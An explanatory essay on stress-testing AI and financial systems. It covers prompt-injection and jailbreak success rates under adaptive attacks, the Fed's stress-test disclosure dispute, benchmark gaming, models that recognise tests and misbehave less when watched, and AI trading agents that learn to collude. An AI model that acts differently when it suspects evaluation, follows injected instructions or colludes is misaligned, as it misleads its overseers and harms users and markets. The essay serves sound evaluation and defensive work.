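An accurate estimate for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk from the request as a whole. Suppose a request has 25 equally common wordings, of which 24 fail once in 10 million answers and one fails once in 1,000. The average failure rate is about 1 in 25,000, which is 400 times the rate for a typical wording. A tester who tried only one wording would probably pick one of the 24 safer ones and underestimate the average.

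The solution is to sample the wordings too. Angell and colleagues estimated the failure probability of all 7,725 rewordings, then used a random 30% of them to predict the worst cases among the rest. If a share *s* of the tested queries have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries will exceed it is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *s* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance is 95%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same request on both sides. Holding out every rewording of some requests would make the test harder.

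Real inputs are the best source of wordings, which is one reason OpenAI based its deployment forecasts on actual conversations. These inputs become outdated as users find new uses for a model, so the tester has to keep collecting new ones. Adaptive attackers are a more serious problem than outdated inputs.

If the mix of inputs changes in a known way, the tester can reweight the existing runs, as in entropy pooling. If surges in the payment example become three times as common, the weight of each surge day rises from 0.002 to 0.006, and the estimated breach rate from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The tester needs new scenarios for surges that are larger or involve a new way of paying.

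## Testing against attackers who adapt

The estimates so far treat failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate, but an attacker looks for a scenario that makes the system fail and then brings it about. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a battery, whose safety depends on how often it fails in normal use and whose security depends on how easily someone can make it fail from a distance.

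### From the average to the maximum

For accidents, the relevant figure is the weighted average of the breach rates. For an attacker, the weights drop out:

attack risk = the highest breach rate among the scenarios the attacker can bring about

In the payments example, the weighted average breach rate was 0.359% a day, but it rises to 60% when an attacker causes the compound shock. A fraudster with a stock of stolen card numbers can do this by waiting until shopping habits change for some other reason, such as a pandemic, and then using all the numbers at once.

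If such an attacker is active on 1% of days, the total breach rate becomes 0.99 × 0.359% + 0.01 × 60% = 0.96%, or about 3.5 breaches a year instead of 1.3.

Judging repairs by the average can also lead to a different choice than judging them by the maximum. The table compares a repair that cuts the breach rate in compound shocks from 60% to 5% with one that cuts the rate in past-type crises from 20% to 5%.

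| | No repair | Compound shocks repaired | Past-type crises repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for accidents | 0.36% | 0.30% | 0.21% |
| Attacker's best choice | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Total with an attacker on 1% of days | 0.96% | 0.50% | 0.81% |

Fixing the system's failures on past-type crises improves the average more, because these crises are ten times as common as compound shocks. But the attacker still succeeds 60% of the time. If the failures on compound shocks are fixed instead, the average barely changes, but the attacker switches to past-type crises and succeeds only 20% of the time. Further work on compound shocks would not lower this attacker's success rate.

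### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that below 5%, the developer would have to cut the chance per try to about 1 in 1,950.

In practice, an attacker's repeated tries are rarely independent. The security company Gray Swan tests language models for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the tries had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

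Some targets were probably easy to break and others very hard. If an attack works 10% of the time on half the targets and never on the rest, it succeeds 5% of the time on the first try, but even with unlimited tries it can't break more than 50% of the targets.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar pattern when it tried to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks. According to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every task had started at 57% and the tries had been independent, the rate would have risen to almost 100%. Testers should therefore measure the success rate over repeated tries instead of calculating it from the first one.

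The cost of each try matters too, because most criminals stop when an attack is no longer profitable. Suppose a successful attack on the payment system earns $50,000 and each try uses up $100 of stolen card numbers. At a 1% success rate, a success takes 100 tries on average and costs $10,000, so the attack is profitable. At 0.1%, a success costs $100,000, so the attack loses money. An attacker who only wants to cause damage may still continue.

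Some attacks are cheap to build. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 building a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Old attacks and adapted ones

Researchers often test a new defence against a published list of attacks that predate it. Several teams have compared these static tests with tests that use attacks developed for that defence.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The reported attack success rate was near zero in most of the original tests. When Nasr and colleagues adapted general search methods to each defence, the rate rose above 90% for most of them. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none exploited errors in the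 scoring.

CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks on an agent running an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used one set of tasks to develop the attacks and a separate set to test them. Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 to resist attacks, then tested it with attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.0 and with new ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of defence against static and adaptive attacks.

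| Study | What they attacked | Old or fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Two defences that change the prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | A model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| CAISI | Agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 | 18% | 94.6% |
| He and colleagues | Small Qwen model, average of each defence's worst result | 21.7% | 41.8% |

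The last two rows exaggerate or obscure the effect of adapting. Gemini's 18% comes from 1,799 prompts involving five tools, while the 94.6% comes from a single calendar scenario. In an email scenario, the new attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time. He et al. ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had chosen for being vulnerable. The CAISI comparison is more convincing because its new attacks also worked in three environments that the attackers hadn't used to develop them.

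The Gemini results also show that an average success rate can understate the risk from an attacker, who would use the best method. Shi and colleagues used three automated search methods in each of the two scenarios. Averaged over all six combinations, the success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5. In the calendar scenario, however, the best method's success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%.

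Attacks adapted to a defence aren't always stronger. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with the three methods. In eight of the 24 combinations, attacks developed on the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defence. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback without making the model much safer. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and report the higher result.

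Newer defences have also done poorly against adaptive attacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites for their users, with 360 attack pages and up to ten rounds of feedback per attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action before any alarm. The attacks' average success rate was 91.87% across ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 for agents that also receive information from the page's code.

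#### Defences that did better

Combining defences helped in the Gemini study. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the success rate of the strongest calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the attack's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which hadn't had the training.

A filter outside the model can also work well when the forbidden output is easy to recognise. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can't search for harmful advice in the same way it searches for a known secret, because harmful advice has no fixed wording.

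The defence can adapt as well. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reviews an agent's actions at the end of each task. If the agent caused harm, a language model turns the failure into a general rule, and the agent receives the relevant rules before later tasks. The table shows the success rates of two adaptive jailbreak attacks against three models.

| Model and attack | No defence | Best existing defence tried | Updating defence |
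|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, first attack | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, second attack | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| GLM 5.2, first attack | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM 5.2, second attack | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, first attack | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, second attack | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The updating defence did better every time, but its large gains were mostly on the model that was easiest to attack. An attacker with a fixed number of tries also has an easier problem than a defender who must keep up for years.

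He et al. trained their own defence on a deliberately varied set of attacks. Six adaptive attacks then succeeded 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack ran on all 40 cases, that is seven successes out of 240 on the first model and nine out of 240 on the second. These are good results, but the same team built the defence and carried out the attacks, so outsiders should try to break it too.

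### Designing the test

"The system resists attack" means little until the tester states what the attacker knows and can do. Security researchers call this a *threat model*. One for the payment system might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cause a breach day |
| Knowledge | How the fraud scoring works, but not the exact cut-off |
| Access | Whether each payment goes through, but not its score |
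| Budget | 5,000 stolen card numbers and 30 days |

The system could pass if an attacker with these means has at most a 5% chance of causing a breach. The tester should set this threshold before the first run, as with accidental shocks.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access, from most to least: everything inside the model, its answers together with their probabilities, and only its answers. A developer usually has more access than outsiders and should use it, since it may make it easy to find attacks that are hard to find from outside.

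In a test, the attacker should normally know how the defence works, because designs leak and attackers can learn a lot by probing. Secrecy gave only modest protection to one defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, which depended on a hidden step. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it.

For each defence, testers start with known attacks and revise them according to how the system responds. They need many attacks of different kinds. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. Testers can group attacks by the weakness they exploit and count each group once, as they do with near-identical crisis scenarios.

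#### Plotting success against effort

An attacker's success rate depends on their budget, such as the number of tries they get, so a single rate describes only one budget. Suppose attacks on system A succeed on 2% of first tries and 60% of the time within 100 tries, while attacks on system B succeed on 5% of first tries but only 15% of the time within 100. A looks safer in a one-try test, but B is much safer against a persistent attacker. Testers should plot the success rate against the number of tries, or against money or hours if those limit the attacker more.

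The success rate of repeated attacks can differ greatly between uses of the same model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-try rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded, even without safeguards.

Testers should also separate the results by type of harm. CAISI's 57% average covered tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files. Testers also need to check that the system can still do its job, since an agent that refuses everything would pass any attack test. In the tests by Le and colleagues, one existing defence reduced attack success on a set of agent tasks from 33% to 2%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 73% to 28%.

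#### Adding human testers

People still find attacks that automated searches miss. On a selection of scenarios from the study by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and human testers succeeded 100% of the time. The human attacks came from a competition that more than 500 people had entered, so part of the human testers' advantage may have come from how many of them there were.

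Public competitions can recruit that many people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. When researchers reused a selection of the attacks, they succeeded against most models nearly 100% of the time within ten queries.

A later competition was harder for attackers because they also had to make the agent hide the harm from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. A few skilled people contributed a disproportionate share of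 the successes, so a competition with different entrants could produce quite different rates.

#### Retesting after every repair

After a repair, the tester should repeat the whole test, not just the attack that prompted the repair, because the attacker will move to the next weakest point.

The tester needs to rerun old attacks as well as try new ones. The old attacks show whether a repair has reopened an earlier weakness, and they allow a fair comparison between versions. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single tries against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate in its coding test. Without a common set of attacks, nobody can tell from these figures whether the model got worse or the attacks got better.

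A system that keeps updating its own defences needs regular retesting even if no engineer changes it. The tester should save a copy of the system's rules with each result, because the rules will be different the following week.

#### Keeping scenarios sealed

Developers will train on any attack they have seen, so the final test needs scenarios they haven't seen. Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but withheld most of the successful attacks, and they plan new scenarios for each future competition. Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments kept out of the model's training.

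Recent models have improved a lot on such tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The 129 clean results don't establish the 2.3% upper limit on the failure rate that the rule of three would give, because the next attacker won't be a random draw from the previous ones. Willison (2026) makes the same point about 6,000 failed attempts on another system, and still advises against using AI where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

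### Between the average and the maximum

*Distributionally robust* testing covers cases between pure accident and an attacker who can freely choose the scenario, such as when the tester is unsure of the scenario weights or an attacker can make bad days only somewhat more common. The tester considers every set of weights within a fixed distance of the estimated ones and reports the highest average breach rate among them.

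The distance can be relative entropy, the same measure that entropy pooling uses. The worst set of weights then has a simple form:

new weight = old weight × e^(*λ* × breach rate) ÷ total

Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1. The tester raises *λ* until the relative entropy reaches the chosen limit. For the unrepaired payment system, this gives:

| Limit on relative entropy | Ordinary days | Past-type crises | Compound shocks | Breach rate |
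|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.36% |
| 0.001 | 98.5% | 1.30% | 0.22% | 0.49% |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 1.86% | 0.67% | 0.87% |
| 0.05 | 95.4% | 2.63% | 1.98% | 1.81% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

The result ranges from the ordinary average, when the limit is zero, to the attacker's maximum, when there is no limit. In between, the formula increases the frequency of the most damaging scenarios the most. At a limit of 0.01, compound shocks become nearly seven times as common and past-type crises nearly twice as common.

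Past data can suggest a reasonable limit. If crisis days rose from 1.1% of one decade to 3% of the next, the relative entropy between the two would be about 0.011. A system that passes with a limit of 0.01 could cope with nearly that much change, whichever kind of crisis became more common.

The calculation with an attacker on 1% of days is a simpler version of the same idea. It limits the share of days the attacker controls and assumes the worst on those days, which gives 0.96%. This version suits attackers better, because a shortage of stolen cards is more likely to constrain them than a limit on relative entropy.

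Like entropy pooling, a test based on relative entropy can't add a scenario whose weight was zero. A test based on the Wasserstein distance can add scenarios close to the old ones, but the tester has to decide what "close" means. A doubling of online shopping may seem close to a 50% rise, yet it could cause a different failure.

### Keeping the two figures apart

Worst-case tests can make a system look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would have to find these things out. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, and say they don't represent real-world attack frequencies.

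The measured success rate may not even be an upper bound, because more skilled attackers might have done better. But the objection holds for ordinary risk. An attack success rate of 8.5% per attempt doesn't mean that 8.5% of an agent's tasks will go wrong, since most emails and web pages contain no attack.

It is best to report the two figures separately. For the payment system, the tester would report a breach rate of 0.36% a day from accidental shocks, and 60% for an attacker with the stated knowledge, access and budget. The first figure helps a bank decide how many analysts to employ, while the second is more useful for deciding whether the software should be able to block payments without a person's approval.

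Combining the breach rates for days with and without an attack requires an estimate of how often attacks will happen, which depends partly on the system's weaknesses. If somebody published a working method and the share of days with an attack rose from 1% to 30%, the total breach rate would rise from 0.96% to about 18%, even though the software hadn't changed and both separate rates were still correct.

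## When the tested party or the market reacts

A stress test can mislead even when nobody attacks the system. The owner may prepare for the test's scenarios and little else, or the system may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. In a real crisis, other systems also react to the same shock and can make it worse.

### Should the Federal Reserve publish its models?

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's annual stress test has helped set how much capital each large US bank must hold. The Fed measures capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. The test determines a buffer that the bank holds on top of the ordinary minimum:

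buffer = starting capital − lowest capital in the test + one year's planned dividends

A bank whose capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and that plans dividends worth 0.5% needs a buffer of 3.5%. If the Fed's models underestimate the bank's losses by one percentage point, the buffer is one point too small, so banks have a good reason to study those models.

The Fed kept most of the details secret for years, but in October 2025 it proposed to publish them. The staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, lists what the public would see, including every equation and coefficient, each model's known limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered. The public would also have at least 30 days each autumn to comment on the next scenarios. The Fed would have to invite comments before making a material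 change to a model as well. A change would count as material if it could move any one bank's capital after the test by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

The case for disclosure is partly legal. A test that sets binding requirements is much like a regulation, and US agencies normally have to publish regulations for comment. Bowman (2025), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, says in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that the Fed promised the changes in December 2024 to avoid a lawsuit over the test's legality. Bank groups sued that month anyway. Bowman also complains that results swung too much from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal.

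Disclosure could also improve the models. Aiken and colleagues expect academics, analysts and banks to suggest improvements, and they expect investors to understand each bank's risks better. Banks could plan their lending with less fear of a surprise result. Waller (2025), another Fed governor, supported the proposals for similar reasons.

The main argument for secrecy is that banks will exploit what they learn. Suppose the published model predicts a 2% loss on one kind of loan and a 6% loss on another, while a bank's own analysis suggests these figures should be swapped. If the bank moves $10 billion from the second kind to the first, it cuts its projected losses by $400 million but raises the losses it actually expects by the same amount.

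Governor Michael Barr, the only member to vote against the proposals, expects banks to do this. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) also warns of temporary hedges that reduce a bank's losses in the test but that it couldn't maintain in a real crisis. Comments could weaken the test too, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their requirements but not to those that are too generous. The Fed can't take the details back if disclosing them turns out to be a mistake.

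Barr also worries that banks will rely on the Fed's models instead of developing their own, and will all buy the assets that those models treat leniently. The Fed's staff accept part of this. Aiken and colleagues say disclosure could contribute to a "model monoculture" and delay changes to the models while risks build up.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, describes a discouraging precedent for such delays. Another regulator designed a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, took more than five years to get its models through public comment, and then never updated them. The tests failed to detect the risks that were building before the 2008 crisis.

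GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, quotes a reply to the gaming argument: bank examiners can watch for suspicious changes in portfolios. That would help, but the examiners would need their own estimate of the risks, because the published model would show the $10 billion switch as an improvement.

The likely amount of gaming is still unknown. Barr says the proposal acknowledges that gaming will increase but includes no estimate of its effect on capital. The dispute involved changes to the models as well as disclosure. By Barr's account, the new models for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The staff expected other changes, mainly to the model of bank income, to offset most of this increase.

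#### What the Fed decided

The Fed used new scenarios and models for its 2026 test. But it kept banks' existing buffers until 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Barr dissented again, arguing that the buffers were out of date and the model changes had weakened the test.

The Fed adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by a vote of 6 to 1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules are much the same as the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, Wallstreetcn). The Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on material model changes. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the larger loss will count.

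From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest annual results. It expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half, which is what the arithmetic of averaging suggests. If the results are *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the change from one average to the next is:

(*R*₃ + *R*₂) ÷ 2 − (*R*₂ + *R*₁) ÷ 2 = (*R*₃ − *R*₁) ÷ 2

The drawback is that the buffer responds more slowly to new risks. If a bank's projected loss rises from 3 points to 5, its buffer rises by only one point in the first year.

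Some critics would prefer to separate the stress test from capital requirements. Barr has said he could support this if the Fed raised other requirements to compensate, because the Fed could then change its scenarios quickly. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, made a similar argument on Wallstreetcn, saying that supervisors should use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks have less reason to game a test that doesn't affect their capital requirements, but they may also take it less seriously.

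### When secrecy backfires

Secrecy can distort a bank's decisions as well. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a bank that understands its assets better than the regulator does but wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the regulator publishes its stress-test model, the bank buys assets whose risks that model underestimates. If the regulator keeps it secret, the bank may avoid a good investment for fear that the model will overestimate the risk.

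The regulator can encourage good investments by keeping the model secret and making the test easier to pass. This works less well when banks differ a lot and all face the same pass mark, as Leitner and Williams explain in a 2020 summary for Duke University. Publishing the model is better in that case, because a mark low enough to reassure a cautious bank would let a reckless one take too much risk.

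Sometimes the best policy is to publish part of the model. For example, the regulator could promise to tell banks whenever it values an asset especially highly. A bank that hears nothing infers that the regulator has doubts about the asset and avoids it. Partial disclosure suits banks that don't much mind failing the test, because the regulator would otherwise have to make the test extremely hard. An easy test with a secret model is better for banks that badly want to avoid failing.

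These results depend on how much a bank fears failing and how much it wants the risky asset, and both are hard to measure. They show that neither full disclosure nor full secrecy is always right, but they don't settle the Fed's dispute.

A test can become predictable even when its models are kept secret. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared four rounds of the US tests. Among banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses were almost perfectly correlated between the two years. Banks could therefore guess roughly how they would do, even though the Fed revealed very little about its models at the time.

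Similar portfolios tested under similar scenarios should give similar results, so such results aren't proof of gaming. But a second test that mostly repeats the first adds little information. Glasserman and Tangirala recommend more varied scenarios.

AI testers could combine disclosure with variety by publishing a long list of scenario families and drawing a few at random for each test. Suppose there are 100 families, and a developer has prepared the system for only 20 of them. If the system fails on all the others, its chance of passing a test with three families is:

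20/100 × 19/99 × 18/98 ≈ 0.7%

A developer who has prepared for 80 families would pass such a test 51% of the time, but a test with ten families only 9.5% of the time. Even if the developer can read the whole list, they still have to prepare for nearly all of it. The tester should also keep a few unlisted families to cover other shocks.

### Training towards published benchmarks

A bank has to rearrange its holdings to do better on a stress test, but an AI developer can train the system directly on the test questions or close imitations of them.

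Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on a separate test of general knowledge didn't improve, so the model had become better at Arena-style questions but not better overall.

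A developer can also get a misleading score without training a model specifically for the test. Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Repeating a safety test until one run finds no failures has the same effect.

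Developers often fit their models to public tests by accident, because the tests end up in the text they collect for training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. It had found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original solution, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks.

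The same could happen to the hypothetical payment system. If its developer knows that the test doubles and triples the odds of buying online, they can add a rule that relaxes the cut-off during such a surge. The system then passes but may still fail when shoppers switch to a new payment app. Similarly, an investment manager can balance a portfolio so that its exposures to the tested factors cancel out.

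A tester can check whether a system has been fitted to the published scenarios by changing details that shouldn't matter. If the payment system passes with surges of exactly two and three times the normal level but fails at two and a half, its developer has probably fitted it to the published values. This check can't detect a system that handles every version of the published shock but no other kind, which only tests with withheld families of scenarios can reveal.

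### Models that recognise a test

A system can also tell tests apart from real use and behave differently in each. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect the conditions of a laboratory emissions test, turn on pollution controls during the test, and reduce them on the road. Language models can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation looks like a test, searching its written reasoning for signs of suspicion, or looking for related patterns in its internal activity. These methods can give different results because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or answer correctly when asked but not otherwise consider whether it is being tested.

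*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to classify 1,000 conversations and agent records from 61 sources as tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

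Newer models seem to be much more suspicious of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though this doesn't show that it was convinced. The figure would also mean less if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, so the two rates need to be compared. OpenAI made such a comparison for GPT-5.2, which labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests but nearly all of the traditional evaluations.

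**A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.** Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take secret actions against its users' wishes, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced secret actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

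If a model can detect tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour can be far below its true rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the crises it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of 10% × 10% = 1%. If it misclassifies 5% of real crises as tests, its misbehaviour rate in real crises is 95% × 10% = 9.5%.

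#### Why extreme scenarios give themselves away

Extreme scenarios are common in tests and rare in real life. Suppose a model has 10 million conversations, of which 10,000 are tests. A tenth of the tests involve a bank run, but only one in 100,000 of the real conversations does. That makes 1,000 tests and about 100 real conversations that involve a bank run, so about 91% of the conversations about bank runs are tests.

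Even without counting its conversations, a model can learn that a dramatic situation is usually artificial, because its training data includes writing about AI tests and it was trained on many invented tasks.

Realism can remove other clues, such as made-up company names, tools that never fail, and an opportunity to misbehave that appears at just the right moment. But even if simulated bank runs looked exactly like real ones, a bank run the system encountered would still have a 91% chance of being a test in this example, because there are ten simulated runs for every real one. Adding more ordinary tests wouldn't change that ratio.

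A test can still be useful when the model assigns a high probability to being tested. If the simulated and real bank runs look identical, the model will assign the same probability in both and should behave the same way in both. The test would then give the right failure rate, even if that probability was close to 1. The failure rate becomes misleading when the model behaves differently in tests and in real use, and realism can reduce that difference.

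Testers probably can't make a synthetic crisis indistinguishable from a real one. They have no record of an unprecedented crisis to copy, so some details will be wrong. A real crisis also lasts for weeks and produces evidence that is very hard to fake, such as thousands of consistent reports from unrelated sources. A model might classify the first day of a real bank run as a test and only later classify it as real.

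The tester can at least measure how much the model's behavior changes when a scenario looks like a test. For example, the tester can run each scenario three times, once with a hint that it's a test, once with evidence that it's real, and once with neither. If the model behaves the same way each time, evaluation awareness is less of a concern. If it behaves worse when given evidence that the scenario is real, the tester should report that result alongside the average.

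Developers can go further because they have access to the model's internal activity. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness, and in some cases the model misbehaved more. But suppressing those patterns may have other effects, so the extra misbehaviour isn't necessarily what the model would do in real use.

Finally, a model can make the opposite mistake and treat a real crisis as a test. An agent that treats a real customer's account as fictional might handle it carelessly. Tests should therefore include tasks in which the safe action, such as checking with a person before deleting records, is the same whether or not the situation is real.

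### Many systems reacting to one shock

Barr's warning that banks will all buy the same assets describes a case of *herding*, in which many people or systems make the same choice at the same time. When a shock hits, their reactions can cause *second-round effects*, which are further losses beyond those from the shock itself. In the crash of October 1987, for example, many investors used programs that sold as prices fell. Those sales pushed prices down further, which led the programs to sell more.

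Suppose every 1% fall in a share price makes AI trading systems sell enough to push it down by a further *m*%. If no other buyers step in, the falls add up to:

total fall = first fall × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = first fall ÷ (1 − *m*)

The table assumes that *m* equals the share of trading controlled by similar systems.

| Share of trading by similar systems | Total fall after a 4% shock |
|---|---|
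| 10% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% |

A stress test of one trading system would use the 4% price fall, because a single system hardly affects the price. All the systems could pass that test and still fail together when the price falls by 20%.

Herding can also disrupt payments. Suppose a shopping surge makes each bank's fraud system wrongly block 4% of payments. If the systems make unrelated mistakes, a customer with cards from two banks has a 0.16% chance of being unable to pay with either. If both banks use the same system and it blocks both cards whenever it blocks one, the chance is 4%, or 25 times as high. Repeated attempts to pay might also look like fraud and lead to more blocked payments.

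Using different suppliers may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

#### Experiments with AI traders

Similar models don't always follow the crowd. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models repeat classic experiments in which each trader receives private information and can see what the market has done. The models relied on their private information more than people did, so they herded less. But when the researchers told them to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd when following others was sensible.

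That is encouraging about one cause of herding, copying other traders. It is weaker evidence about whether systems will sell together because they drew the same conclusion from the same news. In real markets, traders who use the same model and data have little private information that could lead them to disagree.

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) let language models trade with one another in a simulated market. The models followed the strategies in their instructions even when these lost money, so firms that give their agents similar instructions could end up making the same trades.

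Trading systems can also learn to act together without communicating. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes simulations in which separate programs trained by trial and error learned to avoid competing hard with one another. The programs earned higher profits, while the market became less liquid and its prices less informative. Replaying recorded prices to a single program couldn't have revealed this behavior.

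#### The Bank of England's work

The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that AI could lead financial firms to take similar positions and react similarly during a crisis. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. The Bank replied in April and is using simulations to study the problem.

The Bank has already run one exercise that covers second-round effects, although it wasn't about AI. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in 2024, about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms said how they would react to a severe market shock. The Bank worked out the combined effect of those reactions and then asked the firms to respond again. Some firms had expected to borrow from banks that, in the exercise, weren't willing to lend to them, a mismatch that separate tests of each firm would have missed.

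An AI version could replace the firms' written answers with their actual systems:

1. Run each system alone on the shock and record what it buys and sells.
2. Run all the systems together in a simulated market, where their trades move the price.
3. Repeat the second step with a larger share of the market using the same model.
4. Compare the total fall in each run with the fall in the first step.

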